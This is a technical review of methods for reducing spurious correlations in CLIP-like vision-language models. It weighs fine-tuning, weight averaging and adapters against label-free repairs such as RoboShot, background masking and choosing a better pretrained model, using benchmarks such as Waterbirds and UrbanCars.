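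### Birds today, vehicles tomorrow

Adila and colleagues argue that fine-tuning "recreates traditional machine learning pipelines", in which people label data and train a model for every task. They want to make models robust without labelled data, training, or anyone identifying the harmful concept by hand. Contrastive adapters need both labelled data and training, so by this standard they don't address the zero-shot setting. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) still separates fine-tuning methods from those that adjust embeddings without retraining and so preserve the zero-shot ability.

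These methods conflict with zero-shot use partly by definition, since a model trained on a task's data is no longer zero-shot on that task. The practical question is what the user gives up. Suppose someone wants to separate waterbirds from landbirds today, and city cars from country vehicles tomorrow. The second task is the UrbanCars benchmark, which Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* to test CLIP and similar models. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Both the background and the object are spurious attributes.

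To switch zero-shot CLIP from classifying birds to classifying sedans and pickups, a user only has to change the prompts. If the user has fine-tuned the model for robustness on birds, they can reuse almost none of that work for the new task.

The class labels cover only the classes that someone chose in advance. The 4,795 Waterbirds training labels distinguish two classes of bird, so they don't cover cars, or even a third class of bird.

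The group labels for the bird task record the background. The vehicle task needs labels for both the background and the nearby object, which combine with the two classes to make eight groups instead of four. Someone has to suspect that an object such as a cow at the roadside affects the model's prediction before anyone can label the objects.

The trained model may also be unable to handle new classes. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *StarFT* that the usual way to fine-tune CLIP puts a new linear classifier on the image encoder and discards the text labels. This makes the model unsuitable for open-vocabulary tasks, where users can name any class. For example, a bird classifier trained this way can only output "waterbird" or "landbird", so it would have to give a pickup one of those labels. Contrastive fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss avoids this problem because it keeps the text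 encoder.

Customers who receive only embeddings can train only linear probes and adapters. Zhang and Ré note that others get only the model's outputs, and a user who receives just the predicted class can't train even a probe or adapter.

### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning changes the image embeddings, which can reduce accuracy on images unlike those in the training set. A model tuned on birds may therefore classify vehicles less accurately, even if the user has kept the text encoder. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, use a small linear model to explain how this happens.

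In a numerical example, each input consists of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pretraining has produced the feature $x_1 + x_2$. In every training example, $x_2$ is 0. A linear probe keeps this feature fixed and learns a multiplier of 2, which gives the right answer for all inputs, including those with a nonzero $x_2$.

Fine-tuning changes the feature as well. The prediction is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where the multiplier $v$ starts at 0 and the feature's weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ start at 1. Because $x_2$ is always 0 in training, $b_2$ has no gradient and stays at 1. With very small training steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends where

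$$v\,b_1 = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad b_1^2 - v^2 = 1$$

This gives $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The model is now right on every training example, but for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it predicts 1.25 instead of 2. Fine-tuning has scaled up the feature only in the direction that the training data covers.

Early stopping wouldn't help, because $v$ rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. With perfect pretrained features and a randomly initialised last layer, fine-tuning has some error outside the span of the training data throughout training, while a linear probe ends with none. Fitting a linear probe first and fine-tuning from there fixes this. In the example, $v$ then starts at 2 and the training loss is already zero, so the feature doesn't change.

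They compared the three approaches on real networks, including CLIP. The table shows accuracy averaged over six training datasets and ten test sets that differ from them, for instance by using sketches instead of photographs.

| Method | Images like the training data (%) | Shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

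The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The other two closely resemble the original data, so the theory predicts that fine-tuning does little harm there.

The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of images like the training data by 0.0188 on average, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that shifted images move less, but they moved only 11% less, so real networks also change a lot in directions that the simple model leaves unchanged. Starting from a linear probe cut both distances to about 0.001, which fits the theory.

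### Averaging the original and the tuned model

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a remedy that works after fine-tuning has finished. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when there is no reason to choose another value. The next table gives their results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on five shifted sets of ImageNet classes.

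| Model | ImageNet (%) | Shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Every weight fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| The same, averaged with the original | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Only a linear classifier trained | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| The same, averaged with the original | 83.7 | 75.9 |

When training changes every weight, the averaged model beats both models it was made from, on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Running it takes no more compute than running either of them.

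The reason is clearest when training changes only the linear classifier. For an embedding $u$ and classifier weights $W_0$ and $W_1$,

$$u^\top\big((1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big) = (1-\alpha)\,u^\top W_0 + \alpha\,u^\top W_1$$

so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, and the more confident model tends to win. Suppose the original model gives a sketch of a lemon a score of 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the tuned model gives it 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the combined answer is correct. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was usually the more confident one on shifted images, and the tuned model on ImageNet.

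This identity doesn't hold for a whole network. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually gives accuracy no better than guessing. WiSE-FT seems to work because the tuned model started from the original and stayed close enough to it that accuracy remains high all along the line between their weights.

Without such a remedy, a user might never notice the damage. In one comparison, switching between two learning rates changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy on shifted images by as much as 8 points.

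Averaging is less clearly suited to removing a spurious correlation. In the ImageNet tests, fine-tuning introduced the weakness, and averaging with the original model helped correct it. On Waterbirds, zero-shot CLIP already relies on the background, so averaging it with a repaired model could restore some of that reliance.

### How much zero-shot accuracy does CLIP lose?

The classes stayed the same in those experiments and only the images changed, but for the user who moves from birds to vehicles, the classes change too. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, measured this kind of loss by fine-tuning a small CLIP model on one task and testing its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images from 100 everyday classes. The original model scored 61.3%, and the table shows how much of that accuracy remained after fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes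 most of the weights and trains small additions to them.

| Training task | Full fine-tuning, accuracy on the task (%) | Full fine-tuning, share of CIFAR-100 accuracy kept (%) | LoRA, accuracy on the task (%) | LoRA, share of CIFAR-100 accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 97.2 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| Pet breeds | 88.3 | 21.8 | 89.9 | 97.7 |
| Textures | 71.8 | 21.4 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
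| Traffic signs | 94.6 | 7.0 | 80.8 | 67.2 |

After full fine-tuning on traffic signs, the model classified only about 4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. With LoRA, it kept much more of its zero-shot accuracy in every case, though it learned the traffic-sign task less well. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, as in WiSE-FT, also helped. After fine-tuning on satellite images, averaging raised the share of zero-shot accuracy kept from 43.9% to 90.8%, with 94.5% accuracy on the satellite task itself.

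Some of these losses are smaller on datasets other than CIFAR-100. The model tuned on satellite images kept 84% of its accuracy on photographs of food, while the one tuned on traffic signs kept 9%. Xia also used fewer than 2,000 training images per task and a single family of models. The share of accuracy kept also depends heavily on the learning rate. For models tuned on satellite images, it ranged from 55.0% at the lowest of four rates to 3.7% at the highest.

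A fall in zero-shot accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the image encoder has lost the relevant features. As Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, explain, the embeddings may still separate the classes but no longer line up with the text embeddings of the class names. They therefore fit a new linear probe for the other task before and after fine-tuning, and compare the two accuracies:

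$$\Delta_{\text{LP}} = A_{\text{LP}}(\text{tuned encoder}) - A_{\text{LP}}(\text{original encoder})$$

They tested six ways of fine-tuning the whole model on ten tasks and found losses by this measure with all six, so some of the features do deteriorate. Even the remaining features are of little use to a zero-shot user, because recovering them takes a linear probe, which needs labels.

CLIP lost less zero-shot accuracy in several recent experiments that fine-tuned it on captions rather than on a narrow set of classes. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on long captions lowered average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%, while its own design, which divides the work among several expert networks, lowered it by less than 1%. In *ERCLIP* (2026), training for image retrieval with two of the designs lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 to 6.1 points, and an extra loss term to preserve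 the original behaviour recovered 1.5 to 2.1 points. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) compares seven methods for teaching CLIP how words combine. All seven tuned models scored lower on average than the original across 23 datasets.

Accuracy on other classes can fall even when the weights stay frozen. *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CoOp, a method that learns a prompt from examples of some of a dataset's classes. Over 11 datasets, CoOp raised CLIP's average accuracy on those classes from 69.3% to 82.7%, but lowered it on the remaining classes from 74.2% to 63.2%. A later method, MMA, avoided this trade-off and improved on CLIP for both sets of classes, reaching 83.2% and 76.8%. When Wang and colleagues continued CoOp's training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, accuracy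 on the remaining classes returned to 74.0%. Users of a learned prompt can also go back to the ordinary prompt for the next task.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fine-tuning for accuracy, so it may not carry over exactly to methods that target the worst group. *UNMASK* (2026) is a rare direct test on language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the models sorted news by topic, a task they weren't trained on, JTT scored 9.0 points above ERM with one model and 12.6 points below it with another. Most of the other methods for removing spurious correlations did slightly worse than ERM, so robust training doesn't guarantee better results on other tasks.

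Fine-tuning on one task can also make a model rely more on a spurious attribute in another. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with its own contrastive loss and then tested it on Waterbirds without further training. Accuracy fell for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the two groups where zero-shot CLIP already performed poorly.

### Can the user avoid these costs?

Damage to other tasks matters only if one model has to do everything. A user who has the weights can keep a copy of the original model and use it for vehicles. Adapters make this even easier. Zhang and Ré left the pretrained model unchanged and trained adapters with only 0.1% to 0.3% as many weights. The user can apply the bird adapter to birds and leave it off for vehicles, but the vehicles then get ordinary zero-shot classification, with whatever biases CLIP already had.

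A developer might instead train once for all users. Kim and colleagues tried this with StarFT, which fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tries to stop it from learning new spurious cues. A language model suggests backgrounds, textures and other features that could mislead a classifier. Training uses captions such as "a photo of a [class] in the mountains" and penalises the model if its responses to the wrong-class captions differ from those of the original CLIP. They report gains of 14.3% in worst-group accuracy and 3.0% in average accuracy on Waterbirds, which the model had never trained on. The method needs ImageNet's class labels, but a user classifying bird photographs doesn't have to label or train anything. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning and zero-shot use can be compatible, although one artificial benchmark can't show how many other tasks would benefit.

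The number of labels needed may also be too small to matter. Even Adila and colleagues use about 100 labelled images for validation in one variant of their own method, RoboShot. A contrastive adapter improved on zero-shot CLIP with only 100 training images, though choosing its settings took more labels. At five seconds an image, labelling 100 images takes about eight minutes. Labelling the full Waterbirds training set takes almost seven hours, compared with half an hour to train an adapter on it.

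Zero-shot users who care about the worst group can't avoid labels altogether. Sarridis and colleagues point out that zero-shot use has no stage at which anyone corrects a model for the task, so biases from pretraining reach users directly. Of the 194 models they tested, two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 83.1% and 83.0%, but on UrbanCars the first scored 86.4% on the worst group and the second 31.2%. Someone comparing the two by overall accuracy would have missed this difference. Model size wasn't a reliable guide either, since its rank correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 0.05.

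However, a rough test needs only 80 labelled images for the birds and 160 for the vehicles, plus the effort of finding examples of the rare groups. With 20 images per group, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, which is small enough to tell those two models apart. The same labels could also help to choose settings for a repair. The need for some labels is therefore a weaker objection to fine-tuning than it first seems, but most of the methods need far more labels for training than a test does.

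### Which users are affected?

A conservation group that counts the same species every season has little reason to worry about this conflict. It knows its classes, can spread the cost of labelling over years of use, and doesn't need its model to keep recognising vehicles after fine-tuning. Zero-shot accuracy may also be too low to be useful, as CLIP's was on satellite images.

The conflict is greatest for a service that lets the public search photographs with any words they choose. The classes are unknown until a query arrives, so nobody can label examples in advance, and there is no time to train even a small adapter before answering. Only a repair that works across tasks could help such a service.

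An analyst with a new task every week is somewhere in between. If she can get the embeddings, adapters make training a small part of the work, and her main problem is labelling each new set of classes and working out which attributes might mislead the model. If the interface returns only predicted classes, she can't train on the embeddings even with labels, but she could still use labels to find groups on which the model does poorly and to compare prompts.

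## What can be done without labels or training?

A user who can neither label examples nor train a model can only repair the embeddings using text or pick a pretrained model that relies less on misleading cues. RoboShot, which repairs embeddings, usually raises worst-group accuracy by a few points and sometimes by more than 20, but lowers it for a few models. Worst-group accuracy differs by more than that between public models, but it is hard to know which one to pick without labels.

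### Removing a direction from the embedding

CLIP places images and texts in one space, so a phrase can pick out a direction in the image embeddings. RoboShot, by Adila and colleagues, uses this in five steps:

1. Ask a language model which misleading differences there are between the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, it might answer "water background" and "land background".
2. Pass both phrases through the text encoder, subtract one embedding from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a harmful direction $v$.
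3. Ask for the true differences, such as a long or a short beak, and compute a helpful direction $u$ in the same way.
4. Subtract from the image embedding $x$ its component along $v$.
5. Add to the result its component along $u$, then classify as usual.

Steps 4 and 5 are

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{x^\top v}{v^\top v}\, v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{x^\top u}{u^\top u}\, u$$

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a landbird over water. Let $z_w$ stand for water and $z_b$ for landbird, two vectors of length 1 at right angles, with $-z_w$ for land and $-z_b$ for waterbird. In this example, the image embedding contains more water than bird, and each class name carries some of its usual background:

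$$x = 0.7\,z_w + 0.3\,z_b, \qquad c_{\text{waterbird}} = 0.4\,z_w - 0.6\,z_b, \qquad c_{\text{landbird}} = -0.4\,z_w + 0.6\,z_b$$

The score for waterbird is $0.28 - 0.18 = 0.10$ and the score for landbird is $-0.10$, so the model wrongly predicts waterbird. Suppose the language model's phrases give the slightly inaccurate direction $v = 0.9\,z_w + 0.1\,z_b$. Removing $v$ leaves about $-0.024\,z_w + 0.220\,z_b$. The scores are now about $-0.14$ for waterbird and $0.14$ for landbird, so the model correctly predicts landbird. Boosting $u = 0.1\,z_w + 0.9\,z_b$ widens the gap, giving scores of $-0.26$ and $0.26$.

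With the same numbers, the method can do harm in two ways. First, images that fit the correlation lose some of their margin, because the background was helping to classify them. A landbird on land, $-0.7\,z_w + 0.3\,z_b$, starts with a landbird score of 0.46, and removing $v$ cuts this to 0.24. Second, if the language model's phrases mix bird and background equally, so that $v = 0.5\,z_w + 0.5\,z_b$, removing $v$ from the landbird over water raises its waterbird score from 0.10 to 0.20.

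### What the theory assumes

Adila and colleagues prove bounds for a model of this kind with $k$ concepts at right angles to one another. Each concept is harmful, helpful or neutral. Each direction from the language model has a fixed coefficient $\gamma$ on the concept it is meant to capture and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on the others. The main result for helpful concepts also assumes that the image's harmful coefficients are zero or negative. The expected coefficient of a helpful concept then grows by a factor of at least

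$$1 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + (k-1)\sigma^2}$$

Without noise, this factor is 2 and the harmful coefficient shrinks to zero. But the noise adds up over concepts. With 101 concepts and noise a tenth the size of $\gamma$, the factor is 1.5, and the tighter of their two bounds for removal guarantees only that about half of the harmful coefficient is removed.

These statements concern average coefficients, not accuracy. Real concepts are also unlikely to be at right angles to each other. In CLIP's embedding, "land" probably overlaps with sky, cattle and other things that appear in photographs of land.

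### Results on nine datasets

The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 15.98 points in worst-group accuracy. I find this hard to reconcile with the detailed results, which the next table summarises as changes from plain zero-shot classification.

| Dataset | What the groups are | Models | Mean change, worst group (points) | Range, worst group | Range, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
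| Waterbirds | bird and background | 4 | +13.5 | −9.3 to +26.5 | −21.1 to +1.3 |
| CelebA | hair colour and gender | 4 | +5.0 | −2.5 to +8.3 | +3.7 to +4.9 |
| PACS | style of image | 4 | +3.0 | −3.3 to +6.9 | −0.8 to +0.3 |
| VLCS | source of photograph | 4 | +7.0 | +0.3 to +12.5 | −1.5 to +0.9 |
| CXR14 (chest X-rays) | the two classes | 1 | +12.7 | – | +0.9 |
| CivilComments | identity mentioned | 2 | +5.4 | +1.7 to +9.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 |
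| HateXplain (offensive posts) | identity mentioned | 2 | +10.4 | +6.8 to +14.0 | −3.1 to +0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | type of product | 2 | +0.3 | +0.2 to +0.4 | −0.1 to +1.7 |
| Gender Bias (texts) | the two classes | 2 | +0.7 | +0.1 to +1.2 | +0.1 to +0.3 |

The mean gain over all 25 combinations of model and dataset is about 6.4 points, and it is only about 10 even with the best model on each dataset. The method usually helps, raising worst-group accuracy in 22 of the 25 cases, but 6.4 points is a better guide than 15.98 to what a user should expect.

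The abstract also calls the loss of average accuracy trivial, which is true of most datasets, but on Waterbirds three of the four models lost between 9 and 21 points. Some of the gains are also based on very few examples. By the paper's count, the smallest groups have 20 images in VLCS and CXR14 and six posts in HateXplain.

On CivilComments and HateXplain, RoboShot's harmful directions came from the datasets' annotations of which identities a text mentions, not from a language model. These two results therefore don't test the claim that RoboShot works without anyone identifying the harmful concept.

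The largest loss was on Waterbirds with ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, where worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0%. Adila and colleagues found that ALIGN's text encoder barely separates the harmful phrases from the helpful ones, which produces the badly mixed direction described above. Boosting alone would have raised ALIGN's score to 56.4%, but a user without labels couldn't have known that.

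RoboShot's results also depend on the language model. On Waterbirds, with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, it reached 54.4% accuracy on the worst group using ChatGPT and between 32.4% and 39.9% using three weaker models (Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA), compared with 27.9% for zero-shot classification. On PACS, all three weaker models lowered worst-group accuracy below the zero-shot baseline. Across four datasets, RoboShot with a weaker model beat that baseline in only six of twelve comparisons, although the paper says that it still outperforms zero-shot classification with weaker models.

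### Does it match fine-tuned models?

Adila and colleagues write in their introduction that RoboShot sometimes matches or outperforms fine-tuned models, but their tables don't include this comparison. Zaazou and Thomas compared RoboShot with trained methods, using a CLIP ViT-B/16. In their second task, the model has to tell men from women in composite pictures, where women are usually in kitchens and men on construction sites.

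| Method | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Men and women, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| RoboShot | 58.0 | 52.5 |
| Linear probe with ERM | 61.6 | 23.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.3 | 66.8 |

So the claim holds against ordinary training on skewed data, but not against training designed for robustness. On Waterbirds with the ViT-L/14 encoder, RoboShot reached 45.2% in the original paper, while a contrastive adapter reached 86.9%.

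RoboShot's trained variant narrows this gap only a little. It learns a matrix $\Pi$ that transforms every embedding, using unlabelled training images and the loss

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} (\Pi x)^\top v^j - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} (\Pi x)^\top u^k$$

for $S$ harmful and $R$ helpful directions. This loss is linear in $\Pi$, so it has no minimum, and training could lower it forever. Something else has to decide when to stop, which explains why the variant needs a labelled validation set. With 100 labelled examples, worst-group accuracy was 12.4 points above RoboShot's on VLCS and about 3 points above it on CelebA and PACS, but 0.9 points below it on Waterbirds.

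### Naming the attribute in words

A user who suspects that the model relies on the background can mention the background in the prompts. Waterbirds then has four prompts instead of two, such as "landbird with water background", and the model assigns each image the class named in the closest prompt. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the four models that Adila and colleagues tested.

| Model | Waterbirds, zero-shot (%) | Waterbirds, groups named (%) | Waterbirds, RoboShot (%) | CelebA, zero-shot (%) | CelebA, groups named (%) | CelebA, RoboShot (%) |
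|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 10.4 | 45.2 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 82.6 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 | 5.8 | 41.0 | 77.2 | 67.4 | 83.4 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 | 29.4 | 54.8 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 77.2 |

On these two datasets, naming the groups helped only the smallest CLIP model. On PACS, it helped three of the four models, by up to 6.8 points, but lowered ALIGN's score by 12.1 points.

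The landbird example suggests why such prompts are unreliable. If adding "with water background" moves both class names towards water by the same amount, the image's scores for both rise equally, and "waterbird" still scores 0.20 higher. The longer prompt helps only if spelling out the background weakens the link between the word "waterbird" and water, which CLIP's training does not ensure.

Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, edit the embeddings of the class names instead. As Adila and colleagues describe it, the method removes harmful concepts from these embeddings, and a person has to specify the concepts. Editing the names rather than the images may matter less than it seems. If $P$ is the matrix that removes a direction, then

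$$(Px)^\top c = x^\top (Pc)$$

so, apart from any rescaling, the scores are the same either way. The main differences from RoboShot are that a person chooses the direction and that nothing boosts the helpful features.

Even when the right attribute is known, the result depends on how it is worded. When Adila and colleagues removed the direction between the embeddings of "land" and "water", CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then asked a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaged those concepts' embeddings, so that incidental associations would partly cancel out. Removing the direction between the averaged embeddings raised worst-group accuracy to 55.1%, but average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%.

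### Removing the background itself

Zaazou and Thomas (2026) go further than RoboShot by retraining the encoder on cut-out objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Their method relies on the embedding of an image being roughly the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. They embedded an object, a background and the two combined, then measured the cosine similarity between the combined embedding and the sum of the other two. With ViT-B/16 encoders, this was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for encoders trained without text. If the embeddings roughly add, then averaging them for one object over many backgrounds gives the object's embedding plus a constant, with noise whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of backgrounds.

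Retraining the encoder requires no class labels, but the score above 90% on Waterbirds came from a linear probe, which does require them. Retraining raised CLIP's zero-shot score from 51.3% to 72.1% and SigLIP 2's from 50.9% to 59.1%. These gains are still larger than RoboShot's on the same models.

Somebody could do this training once for a broad category and share the encoder. Retraining an encoder on vehicles, with trucks deliberately left out, raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on real photographs of cars and trucks from 56.5% to 63.1%. But the encoder gets worse at recognising backgrounds, and the method can't help when the misleading attribute is part of the object, as gender is in CelebA.

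A cruder approach is to black out the background before giving the image to the model. Zawish and Davy (2026) tested this on eight datasets in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, using software that separates object from background without labels. They also discarded half of the image patches to save computation, so the results reflect both changes. In relative terms, worst-group accuracy rose by 82.5% on UrbanCars and 25.6% on Waterbirds, but fell by 70.0% on ImageNet-9 and 39.7% on MetaShifts. Mean accuracy over the eight datasets fell from 79.9% to 48.2%.

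Zawish and Davy propose a label-free test of whether masking will help. It compares how closely the background patches and the object patches match a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird", and predicts that masking will help if the background matches better. The test was right on seven of the eight datasets ($p = 0.035$). On one of those seven, accuracy was zero with and without masking, and excluding it leaves six of seven ($p = 0.063$).

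A more serious problem is that the labelling of object and background depended on where the researchers expected the misleading cue to be. When they expected it in the background, their software labelled the part of the image that matched the prompt less well as the object. When they expected it in the object, the software labelled the better-matching part as the object. As described, this nearly fixes the test's result in advance, so its success may mostly reflect the researchers' correct expectations. A user would need to know where the misleading cue lies before running the test.

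### Choosing a better pretrained model

A user can also choose a different model instead of changing the embeddings. Sarridis and colleagues calculated how strongly various properties of their 194 public models correlate with the models' rank on three benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in rank, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
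|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The correlation of 0.05 with model size on UrbanCars depends somewhat on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues used a standard set of 80 templates, it rose to 0.19, and the correlation with data size rose to 0.49.

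On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for images where the background and co-occurring object both fit the car, but 0.16 where both conflicted with it. For data size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

These correlations can't show what would happen if a developer changed one property and kept the rest the same, because large models also tend to have more training data and newer designs. The 194 models come from only 16 families and 24 training datasets, so they are far from 194 independent observations. Part of the link with data size may come from a few models with tiny training sets. Those trained on 13 million examples get only 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet, which is too low for practical use.

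Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models that differed only in size. Larger models did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars they did worse by 4.2 points on average, but they did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. In one SigLIP 2 series, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as size increased. That looks more like erratic variation than steady harm from scale.

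The evidence for careful selection of training data is weaker than the reported advantage of up to 25 points suggests. That figure compares models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, with models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size (78.7% against 54.1% on the worst group of UrbanCars). These are averages over different architectures, so the paper is wrong to attribute the gap to "curation alone". Other rows of the same table don't show this advantage. Models trained on DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered, both average 62.0%, and models trained on the curated MetaCLIP2-2.5B average only 49.7%.

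Individual scores may be more useful to a user than the correlations. With no labels or training, one SigLIP model scored 89.2% on the worst group of CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The CelebA score is close to what a contrastive adapter achieved with CLIP. But picking the best of 194 models by their test scores overstates how accurate that model is, and a good score on one task only partly predicts a good score on another. Six models were in the top 20 on both benchmarks, compared with about two expected by chance.

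### Are backgrounds really to blame?

Most of these repairs assume that the model fails because of the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) question this assumption for CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set with common backgrounds and a hard set with unusual ones. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, and the usual explanation is the difference in backgrounds.

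To check this, they grouped the patches of each image into regions, hid one region at a time from the model, and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. By this measure, only 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set were background-driven. These errors affected 2.0% of all images in the easy set and 3.4% in the hard set, so they account for about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference between the sets. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

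This count probably misses some of the background's influence. In the landbird example, the model could attend mostly to the bird and still answer "waterbird" because of the water. The method would then record the error as a confusion between similar birds. Both the background and the birds' similarity can contribute to the same error, and a heat map can't easily separate their effects.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues changed the backgrounds directly. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though some classes lost little or nothing and others lost more than 50 points. By their heat-map criterion, 15.6% of the errors on the edited images were background-driven, or seven or eight of every hundred images. That is much smaller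 than the fall in accuracy, so it's plausible either that the criterion misses many cases or that the editing made the objects themselves harder to recognise.

Backgrounds therefore matter a good deal for some classes, but they aren't necessarily the cause when accuracy drops on unusual photographs. If the model confuses two species because they look alike, neither removing a background direction nor masking will help.
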